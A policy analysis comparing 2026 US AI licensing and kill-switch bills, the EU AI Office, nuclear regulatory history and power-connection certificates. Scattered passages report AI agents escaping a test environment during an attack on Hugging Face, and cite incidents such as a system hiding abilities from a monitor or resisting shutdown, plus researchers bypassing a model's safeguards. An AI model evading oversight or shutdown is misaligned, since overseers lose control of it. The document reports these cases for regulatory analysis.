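A license to start training would have to work differently, since there would be no model to test. The developer could submit only a plan covering the size of the run, the data, the security of the weights, the tests it would carry out during training, and the results that would make it stop. The authority could then decide at agreed stages whether training may continue. This license would still come much closer in time to the danger than a power contract does, because the developer would apply shortly before a particular run rather than years before the data center opens. Of the five proposals, only the Sanders–Casar bill would stop developers in general from training, and its sponsors' summary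 does not describe a license for individual runs.

### What the developer submits and who tests the model

The American AI Security Act would have developers give the NSA access to the model, plus information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review.

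The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors, and its paperwork grows with the developer. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the tiers:

- Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its abilities and risks when releasing it, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
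- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, the developer must hire an "independent verification organization", an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department, which can see its unredacted records at any time.

This auditor would judge whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This standard is peculiar because auditors would have to estimate a new model's benefits as well as its dangers, and a developer could justify a larger risk by promising a larger benefit. After receiving the assessment, the developer would have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the auditor would then have 7 days to judge whether they were adequate. The sponsors' summary includes no requirement that a model receive a good assessment before release.

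Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the developer pays for the audit, which creates a conflict of interest. To limit it, the FRONTIER Act would require auditors to submit their methods for approval and prove their independence from the AI industry. Commerce would have to revoke an auditor's license if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the auditor had reported the problem and the developer had ignored it. The bill would also protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the license would be the main penalty for careless work.

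Anthropic's draft bill would only require evaluators to register. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes no standard they must meet and reports that they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wants evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees.

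### How long the authority has

The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to evaluate a model, with the option of another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This would protect companies from a slow agency, but if the agency had too few staff, developers could release models it had no time to test. A law could instead treat a missed deadline as a refusal, though the agency would then have little reason to hurry.

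Thirty days looks workable for a first round of tests, judging by how quickly Britain's AI Security Institute reported on Mythos. It is unclear whether the NSA could work as quickly, since it would have to test models from every covered developer and retest each one after a substantial modification.

Amodei's proposal includes a different kind of delay, in which a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build later ones. This covers internal use, which a release license misses. The Hugging Face attack shows why that matters, because one of the models involved was unreleased, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic plans to try its own 14-day wait, InfoCom reports, and has postponed the start of its next frontier training run from November to January to improve its security and alignment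 work.

### Orders to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act gives the most detailed procedure. The Commerce Secretary would first have to reach a preliminary view that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order against training, release or internal use. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if there was no time.

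A developer has 10 days after receiving a provisional order to request a hearing, and Commerce has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. If the developer asks on day 10 and Commerce uses all its time, the decision comes on day 40. The provisional order expires on day 45, leaving Commerce five days to issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed with new findings. If Commerce misses that deadline, it cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts, so a disorganized agency could lose its power over a model it still considered dangerous.

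An order could cover one model, one group of users or one means of access. It would also apply to altered versions of a model and to new models trained largely on the original's outputs. A utility dispatcher could not make these distinctions by cutting power to a campus. At a site that both trains models and stores hospital records, the Secretary could stop the training run and leave the records online.

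A developer that ignored the order would face civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, which a one-gigawatt campus earns in under seven hours at the prices used earlier. The criminal penalties, which include up to 10 years in prison for willful violations, would be a stronger deterrent.

Homeland Security could intervene under the AI Kill Switch Act only after an incident, such as a system hiding its abilities from a monitor, interfering with a shutdown, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The department could make the company stop running the model, cut off users or shut the system down, and the company would have to preserve the weights and records for investigators. Inspectors could visit the site to check. But the bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face did not count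 because it began in a test. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment.

Anthropic's draft requires the danger to be foreseeable and imminent, to meet the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. The government could act before the harm occurred, but it would have to convince a judge without any precedent to cite.

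### Monitoring after approval

A licensing authority needs to keep reviewing models after it approves them, because developers keep modifying them and users keep finding new uses for them. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would have seven days to report new information that undermined an earlier assessment, and 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. Commerce could also order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill counts any loss of control over a model as such an incident, even if nobody is hurt, so Commerce would have had a clear reason to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

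The office responsible for all this would license auditors, read incident reports, review thresholds and write several sets of rules, three of them within 180 days. But according to the title of one analysis on the forum LessWrong, the FRONTIER Act "barely creates its implementing office", although the bill does allow the office to collect fees.

Revocation works well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the company can switch off access, but it does much less once the developer has published the model's weights. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them evade it. People who had already downloaded the weights could keep running the model, including on computers in other countries. For open models, only the decision before release can reliably prevent harm, which strengthens the case for a license over an emergency power.

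Sanders and Casar want their agency to monitor frontier systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist a shutdown command. A company that broke the rules could face what they call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

### Appeals

The main difference between the bills is whether a model keeps running while its developer challenges a suspension. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model stays suspended. The developer first gets a hearing at the Commerce Department, where the Secretary has to show adequate evidence. Except for constitutional claims, a federal court in Washington, D.C. can review only the final order, and it can overturn that order only if it was unlawful or unreasonable on the evidence.

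The AI Kill Switch Act is faster and gives companies less protection. A company has 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and the request does not suspend the order. If the department does not answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

Anthropic's draft reverses this. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the model would keep running until a judge in Washington agreed to stop it. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that Anthropic also argued for court orders in a letter to California's governor, and that it opposed "kill switches" for whole models, preferring narrower measures such as cutting off one customer. Going to court first guards against an official who wants to punish a company for political reasons,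 but it takes time, and the government has little time when a risk is imminent.

### The June 2026 order and the controls on Anthropic

Federal policy currently rejects licensing. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 directs agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order also disclaims any power to require licenses, preclearance or permits for new models.

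In the same month, the Commerce Department used export-control law to require something like a license. It ordered Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The models stayed offline for nearly three weeks, until the department lifted the controls.

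Export law normally governs transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the law's use against Anthropic unprecedented and reports doubts about whether the law covers merely using a model. No published standard defined what made a model too dangerous, and a restriction aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. Under a licensing statute, Anthropic would at least have known in advance which tests to pass and how to get the decision reviewed.

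Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, makes the strongest criticism of Anthropic's draft, arguing that it could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. In June the government acted without asking a judge. Under the draft, Commerce would have to persuade one, and nobody else in the federal government could step in. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic has told lawmakers it will rewrite the wording that overrides other laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

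### What the bills leave to energy and land agencies

No energy or land regulator has a named role in the published texts, summaries and press accounts of these five proposals. The American AI Security Act comes closest, since Commerce would coordinate with the Defense Department, the NSA and "other designated officials", who could in principle include someone from the Energy Department.

Two of the proposals would go further and shut out federal energy agencies. Anthropic's draft bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Under the FRONTIER Act, no federal official, including the President, could restrict or set conditions on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the emergency procedure.

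If the Energy Department leased land for a campus and reserved the right to halt a training run when evaluators found such a risk, that lease term would probably be unenforceable, and the tenant could sue. FERC could not order a disconnection on those grounds either. The clause would not affect disconnections made to protect the grid, and it does not address risks that are serious but not imminent.

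The FRONTIER Act would also bar states and local governments from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, accept outside audits or report safety incidents. Even the mildest version of piggybacking, in which a state utility commission or township asks a campus's AI developer for its safety plan, would be forbidden. Laws that do not target AI developers would survive, so a state could still cut power to all large customers first in a shortage. Trahan's reworked version, which would override only weaker state laws, might leave states more room to regulate.

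### The EU AI Office

The European Union already has a specialist regulator for the most powerful models, the AI Office. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up in 2024. In 2025 the office had about 125 staff, many of whom did other work, such as supporting research and helping companies adopt AI.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", though the developer can argue otherwise. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and a 20-megawatt site with Blackwell chips could reach it in under 12 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the threshold. It then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

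The Office's first large task was to turn these duties into steps companies could follow. Independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the law. The duties took effect in August 2025, and for the first year the Office worked with the signatories informally because it could not yet punish anyone.

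The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and they can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

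The Office can do most of what a licensing authority would do, but developers don't need its approval. A company that has notified the Commission and done its own tests can release a model without waiting for an answer. The Office then has to find a problem and justify an order, whereas under a license the developer would have to justify the release. European customers might use a model for weeks or months before the Office finished evaluating it. But a backlog at the Office doesn't delay releases, so it can choose which models to evaluate.

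The AI Act also applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research. The attack on Hugging Face, a company with French founders and a large Paris office, involved one such unreleased model and took place about three weeks before the Office's powers began.

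## Whether a dedicated authority would avoid the same failings

A national AI authority would have legal power over models, which zoning boards and utility commissions lack. It could still have their other problems, such as a shortage of experts and pressure from people who want projects to go ahead. A similar problem arose with nuclear power in the United States, which one federal agency both promoted and licensed from 1954 until Congress broke the agency up.

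### Reach and expertise

A developer can avoid a condition on its grid connection by splitting a training run across small sites, generating its own power or moving to another state. These methods would not avoid a federal license, which would apply to the company wherever in the country it trained, though training abroad might. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine the practical obstacles to four kinds of AI rule and consider licensing particularly easy to evade. They point to export controls, where governments turned to controlling hardware because software was so hard to track.

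They also doubt that a compute threshold would cover the right models, because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. A dangerous model could therefore fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would require the authority to review many more models, possibly more than its staff could handle.

The authority could hire evaluators, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute, but they would have to decide what counts as a pass. Car crash tests work because they imitate common accidents. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, but each device has a known purpose, so reviewers know what to measure. A general-purpose model has no single purpose. This is a strong objection to a license that certifies a model as reliable for every use, but a weaker one to a license that covers only a few dangerous abilities, some of which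 the British institute already measures. Someone would still have to choose the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

Developers also change their models after release, and the authority would have to decide which changes require a new license. The FDA has begun letting device makers describe some future updates in advance, so that the original approval covers them. Guha and colleagues think this may not suit frontier models, whose uses are much less predictable.

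A dedicated authority would find hiring easier than a utility commission does, because evaluators would be doing the work they trained for, but AI companies would still pay better. A policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, warns that regulators who depend on companies for their knowledge risk being captured by them. It finds no perfect remedy. For example, borrowing staff from industry builds expertise, but those staff may expect to return to industry.

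### The Atomic Energy Commission's conflicting jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the government's nuclear program, which was then mostly a weapons program. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors and gave the commission three jobs: developing weapons, encouraging civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, calls these three jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

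The government was in a hurry mainly because it feared falling behind other countries. Nobody urgently needed the electricity, but Commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. Two years later, his colleague Willard Libby said the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" could kill the technology before it benefited anyone.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a more complex design than the usual water-cooled reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission granted a construction permit anyway, because its rules required only "reasonable assurance" of safety at that stage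 and left the remaining questions for a later operating license. By then the utilities would have spent their money on the plant, and refusing the license would be much harder. An AI authority that licensed training first and release later would also find it harder to refuse the second license, because the developer would already have paid for the training run.

The reactor's fuel partly melted in October 1966, after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant. Nobody was hurt, and the accident doesn't prove that the committee's particular doubts were right. Congress had already reacted to the permit in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish the committee's reports on applications and hold a public hearing on each proposed reactor.

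The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and to promoting nuclear power, according to *Containing the Atom*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work. This became a serious problem when utilities rushed to order reactors in the late 1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had almost five times as much work. Companies were also ordering plants of 800 megawatts or more when nobody had run one much above 200. According to a later edition of Walker's history from the NRC, the average review of a construction permit went from about a year to more than 18 months. A utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition", the same edition reports.

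The AEC's promotional role did not even make it fast, because it had encouraged the boom without hiring enough reviewers. Its staff also lacked the experimental evidence to determine whether emergency cooling would prevent a meltdown in the new, larger reactors. According to another NRC history, questions about a test reactor in Idaho led to controversial hearings, where some scientists from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the commission's assumptions. By then the public had good reason to ask whether an agency that wanted more reactors would admit it if they were unsafe.

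### What the split fixed

On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed the law that divided the AEC. The NRC took over safety, and another new agency took over promotion, weapons and research. Those duties passed to the Energy Department in 1977. Both agencies opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

After the split, the officials who licensed reactors no longer had to increase the number of them, and safety no longer competed with weapons for the same agency's attention. The split did much less to change how regulators thought. Four of the NRC's first five commissioners had worked with the AEC, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026). After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing new plants and that some of the old promotional attitude survived.

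Critics who think the NRC is too close to industry often cite Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In late 2001 the NRC's staff suspected that parts of the reactor's lid were cracking and drafted an order to shut the reactor down by the end of the year. They then let the owner keep it running until mid-February. In March workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel and left only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's costs.

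Companies that want to build new kinds of reactor complain that the NRC is too slow. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023, although the staff had finished the technical review in 2020. In January 2019 Congress told the NRC to write new licensing rules for advanced reactors. The NRC finished them in March 2026, 21 months before the legal deadline, according to Geiger.

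A regulator can be both too lenient and too strict. If it shuts down a working plant, the owner loses money immediately and complains, but if it takes six years to review a new design, the people who might have bought the electricity never notice. A regulator that wants to avoid trouble will therefore be lenient with existing plants and strict with new ones. AI regulation would probably favor models already on sale over new ones for the same reason.

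Washington has recently pushed the NRC to promote nuclear power again. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed it to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear deployment. President Trump's order of May 2025 directed it to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*. The NRC lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff that year, including many of its most senior technical experts. Three of its five commissioners have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners to date. Industry experience alone doesn't prove capture, since the chairman, Ho Nieh, also spent more than 20 years on the NRC's staff.

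The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* finds that the current reforms have made the NRC more efficient, but warns that going further could damage the agency's independence and public confidence in it. The paper also recommends hiring more staff and ending the mandatory hearings that Congress added as a safeguard after the Detroit permit.

Congress could easily repeat the AEC's mistake with AI. Three of the five federal proposals from 2026 give the Commerce Department a central role, and Commerce's main job is to promote American business. The department has the advantage of already housing CAISI, which tests models. But a Commerce Secretary who has to approve AI models and also help American companies sell them would be in much the same position as the AEC was. A separate authority would avoid that, at least until a later Congress or president changed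 its instructions.

### Whether licensing protects large AI companies

Critics of licensing often say it would protect large AI companies from smaller ones. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. When Sam Altman proposed an AI licensing agency in 2023, many people suspected OpenAI of the same motive.

Licensing favors large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If an application costs $10 million in tests, lawyers and security work, it adds 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 1% to that of a $1 billion run. Waiting could hurt a newcomer even more, because during a 30-day review an established company can keep selling its older models, while a start-up with only one model earns nothing.

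Guha and colleagues cite medicine as a warning about licensing. One study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion, and another found that new kinds of medical device faced meaningful competition only from established companies. The drug figure includes research and clinical trials, much of which a responsible company would need anyway, so the license itself costs far less. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the same research, adds that licensing could make safety research harder for people with less money.

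Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report a different concern in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts from government, universities and think tanks, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most worried that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition, and two of those were skeptical. One said the idea of a regulatory barrier "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The other thought AI companies did not yet have this goal because they had not successfully commercialized their products. The largest companies have since done so.

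The interviews are evidence of what informed people feared when the United States had hardly any AI regulation to capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* also warns against concluding that companies had already captured AI policy, and most interviewees did not think they had. The interviewees most often mentioned influence over which problems policymakers discuss, followed by lobbying. For example, companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. The AEC's commissioners made a similar argument about the Soviet Union.

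Supporters of licensing answer the competition objection by proposing high thresholds. At the computing prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $83 million, so a start-up that trains small models would not need a license. But that protection weakens as the same run gets cheaper each year and more companies can afford it. An authority could keep raising the threshold to exempt them, but it would then exempt models as powerful as those it previously licensed.

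Another answer is to exempt open-weight models, which many small companies and researchers rely on. Guha and colleagues point out that open access helps outsiders find a model's flaws. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, so a full exemption would remove the check where it matters most. The EU compromises by excusing open models from some paperwork but not from the safety duties that apply to the most powerful models.

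These answers would also suit a large company that wants weak rules. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named higher compute thresholds and a broad open-source exemption as ways that industry had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act. Cédric O, a former government minister, lobbied on behalf of the French company Mistral for a provision that would have exempted it. The same exemption can protect newcomers or let a powerful developer avoid the rules, so Congress would have to look at who asked for it and which models it covers.

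*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central regulator but agrees that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors. It sees a greater risk from other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers, health care companies and the media, which could press the regulator to hold AI back. These groups would have fewer legal grounds for doing so if the authority's law covered only catastrophic risks than if it also covered workers' well-being, as the safety law in the moratorium bill would.

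In early 2024, none of the interviewees thought companies were trying to shape which institutions would regulate them. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model. That provision does shape which institutions would regulate AI companies. Anthropic may have ordinary reasons for wanting a single responsible agency, but it would also need to persuade only that agency.

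An AI authority would be more vulnerable to capture by the companies it regulates than a utility commission is. It would oversee a handful of very rich companies that know far more about their products than it does, a combination that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies as especially prone to capture. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared the AI industry with the young nuclear industry of the 1950s. The interviewee expected officials to take jobs with the companies they had overseen, because AI policy has few credible leaders who are independent of industry and would stay that way after leaving government. In Michigan, the attorney general could at least take the utility commission to court. A licensing law could provide a similar check by requiring outside experts' reports to be published, as Congress did for reactors in 1957, and by letting other parties challenge an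 approval.

### Presidential control

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would give AI licensing to a cabinet department, whose head the president can fire at any time. In *Bern notice*, an opinion article in The Blaze, Justin Haskins warns that officials could use such a department to favor politically connected companies or advance ideological causes. He prefers to leave more power to the states, partly because someone who captured one state's regulator would not control the whole country. He acknowledges the usual objection that a national industry would find it hard to follow 50 different sets of rules.

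Defenders of a cabinet department can say that presidential control makes it accountable. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the secretary, and Congress can summon the secretary to explain a decision. This largely answers the objection that a township or utility commission should not decide a national question.

The traditional American alternative is an independent commission, whose members serve fixed terms and come from both parties, but it would give less protection from political interference than it once did. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the NRC, the first time a president had fired one of its commissioners. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court has since affirmed the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. That power presumably extends to FERC's commissioners. The president cannot dismiss state utility commissioners,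 though they can face pressure from their governors.

Presidents influenced the NRC even before that ruling. Jimmy Carter replaced its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, after Three Mile Island. Ronald Reagan made Hendrie chairman again in March 1981, which observers saw as a response to slow licensing, Geiger reports. The commission's legal mandate was the same under both presidents.

A president can also weaken an authority by neglecting it. Trump has called the fear of AI taking over the world a "hoax". His order of June 2026 made testing voluntary and, according to a Hoover Institution paper, cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. He had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership. A president with these views could leave a licensing authority without leaders or staff. It might then approve nothing, or let everything through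 if the law treated a missed deadline as approval.

### How long a new authority would take to start

Licensing would need an agency, eligibility rules and testing standards, which Stanford HAI expects to take "months, if not years" to set up. Judging by past agencies, it would probably take years. The NRC opened 100 days after Ford signed the law creating it, but it inherited the AEC's safety work. According to the NRC, the AEC had to write radiation rules for private companies after the 1954 act. It published a draft in 1955, and the rules took effect in 1957.

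The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a closer comparison. Congress created it in July 2010 to protect the customers of banks and lenders. It took over powers and staff from older agencies a year later, and announced its first enforcement action, against the credit card company Capital One, in July 2012, two years after the statute. The bureau could enforce existing consumer laws, whereas an AI authority would have to write its standards first.

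If Congress passed a licensing law in early 2027 and the authority moved as fast as the consumer bureau, its first case would come in early 2029. Developers could release several generations of models before then, since Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 within a few months in 2026. To cover this gap, the Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced development until the agency is ready, but every delay at the agency would then be very expensive for developers. Building on CAISI would be quicker, but would leave the work inside the Commerce Department.

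Using existing energy agencies would not necessarily save time. TSA issued its first pipeline order within three weeks of the Colonial attack because it already had the legal power and a security mission. Electricity regulators needed a new statute for cybersecurity, and almost five years passed before many companies had to be ready for a full audit. Energy agencies would be in the same position as those electricity regulators if they took on AI safety, but with less relevant expertise.

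| Test | Energy and land regulators | Dedicated AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Can refuse a new campus, but approve it years before any particular training run. Developers can split sites or move to another state. | Could review each model and cover developers nationwide. Training abroad and small but capable models could escape. |
| Expertise | Staff know rates, pollution and land use. Electricity regulators learned cybersecurity slowly, and TSA neglected it until a disaster. | Britain's institute shows that a government can hire good testers. Nobody has settled what score a model must get to pass. |
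| Capture | Governors, utilities and counties press for approval. Some local boards refused anyway. | The AEC's promotional role hurt its safety work, and the split cured this only in part. Evidence that licensing would shield large AI companies is mixed. |
| Mandate | Courts read a "public interest" duty narrowly. A legislature could add AI safety, but measurable goals would probably crowd it out. | A statute would settle the question, but no licensing bill is close to passing. |
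| Legitimacy | Residents have a strong claim to decide about noise and wells, and a weak one to decide about a global risk. | Answers to national voters through the president, who could also misuse or neglect it. |
| Time to start | The agencies exist, but grid cybersecurity rules took almost five years to reach full audits. | The consumer bureau took two years to bring its first case, with inherited staff and laws. |

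## Dividing the work between an AI authority and infrastructure agencies

A dedicated AI authority could learn whether a training run is dangerous, but it would need orders, fines and courts to stop one. A utility can withhold power from a data center campus but can't tell what the computers there are doing. Some people therefore want the authority to review the campus and issue a certificate, which the utility, grid operator or land agency would wait for before supplying power or land. Advocates of using energy policy for AI safety favor much the same design.

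American dams and new buildings already go through approvals of this kind. The two systems treat a late certifier in opposite ways.

### Water-quality certificates for dams

FERC licenses most privately owned hydropower dams. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, it can't issue a license until the state where the dam discharges water has had a chance to judge the effect on water quality. The U.S. Code sets out the procedure in *Certification*.

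A dam's owner applies to FERC for a license and asks the state to certify that the discharge will meet water-quality requirements. The state announces the request publicly and can hold a hearing. It can then grant the certificate, grant it with conditions, refuse it or waive its right to decide, as NAWM's *Clean Water Act Section 401 Water Quality Certification* explains. FERC can't license the dam if the state refuses, and any conditions the state sets become terms of the federal license. In 1994 the Supreme Court let Washington State use this power to require a minimum flow of water below a dam to protect fish, so FERC's staff did not have to work out how much water salmon need.

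The state must act within a "reasonable period" of no more than one year from the request. If it doesn't, it loses its right to decide, and FERC can proceed without a certificate.

States and companies have sometimes agreed to get around the deadline. PacifiCorp, which owned dams on the Klamath River in California and Oregon, kept withdrawing and resubmitting its requests so that the clock would restart while the parties negotiated over the dams' future. More than a decade after the first filing, the states still had not decided, according to Cozen O'Connor's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Strict One-Year Deadline on State Waivers*. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, which lives downstream and had no part in the agreement, went to court. In January 2019 the judges ruled that resubmitting a request does not start a new period, so both states had lost the right to decide (Justia's *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC*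 (2019) summarizes the decision). That August, FERC applied the ruling to the Constitution gas pipeline and decided that New York's 2016 refusal of a certificate did not count because the state had taken too long.

Some data centers already need a state water quality certificate, for example to fill wetlands under a federal permit. *EPA Narrows States' And Tribes' Water Permit Power* (Owens, 2026) lists data centers among the projects that a new federal rule affects. The rule, which EPA (2026) announced on December 2, bars states from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests, limits state reviews to water quality, and lets states change a certificate only if the applicant agrees.

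### Electrical inspections before a building gets power

The contractor for a new building gets an electrical permit from the city, county or state. An inspector checks the wiring against the local electrical code, usually once while the wires are still visible and again when the work is finished. If the wiring fails, the electrician fixes the fault and the inspector comes back. If it passes, the inspection office sends the utility a release, and the utility's crew installs the meter and turns on the power without having to know the code.

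If the inspector is late, the building normally goes without power, because the utility needs the inspector's release and no deadline overrides that requirement. This is tolerable when an inspection takes an hour or two. Since 2023, Texas has let builders hire a qualified outside inspector if the city is more than 15 days late.

The system suits wiring because the code is detailed and the wires stay where the electrician put them. But the utility usually doesn't catch an owner who later adds circuits without a permit, because it checks for a release only once. A one-time check fits an AI campus less well, because the campus can change what it does without any electrical work.

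### A one-gigawatt campus, step by step

Suppose Congress has set up an AI authority under a law drawn mostly from the two systems just described, and a developer wants to build a one-gigawatt campus in Ohio with about 500,000 Blackwell chips.

In January of the first year, the developer asks the local utility for 1,000 megawatts and pays a deposit, and the utility requests a grid study. The grid operators' proposed rules already include deposits and readiness requirements, according to Holland & Knight, so the utility could ask for a receipt from the AI authority in the same packet. To get the receipt, the developer files a site application that names the owner and the companies that will use the computers. It also describes the chips, the generators, the protection of model weights and how staff would stop a training run. The application states that the campus will serve finished models,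 but there is no model to test yet.

The authority reviews the site while the grid study is under way, so its first certificate need not delay anything. If the authority asks for thicker walls or separate networks, the developer can still change the drawings cheaply. The utility then signs a supply contract that keeps the main power off until the authority issues a second certificate allowing operation.

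Construction takes two years and runs on a temporary supply of a few megawatts. In September of the third year the developer applies for the operating certificate, and the authority has 120 days to inspect the finished building and check who the tenants are. It checks the tenants because the utility's customer may not be the company that trains models, as at Saline.

The first 200-megawatt section is ready in January of the fourth year. Although the campus is only a fifth complete, the certificate has to come before this section starts because 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

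If the authority were 60 days late, the rule for dams would remove its say in the decision, and the campus would start without its review. Under the rule for buildings, the campus could not start. At US$3 an hour per chip, a 60-day delay would cost the developer about $430 million for 100,000 idle chips and five times as much for a full gigawatt. The developer might also owe the utility minimum payments. Texas's rule would let the developer hire its own reviewer. This works for wiring because every inspector uses the same code, but AI evaluators have no agreed pass mark, so a developer would be tempted to hire the most lenient one.

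A small provisional connection would be a better compromise. At 10 megawatts, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than seven months, or about half that with lower-precision arithmetic. The developer could install and test equipment during a short delay but couldn't train a frontier model.

In the fifth year, the developer decides to use half the campus to train a new model. Engineers reassign the computers in software, perhaps overnight, and the utility sees roughly the same load. The certificate covers serving models but not training them, so the developer must by law notify the authority 60 days ahead and submit a training plan. If the developer complies, the authority reviews the plan as any licensing body would, and the utility has nothing to do.

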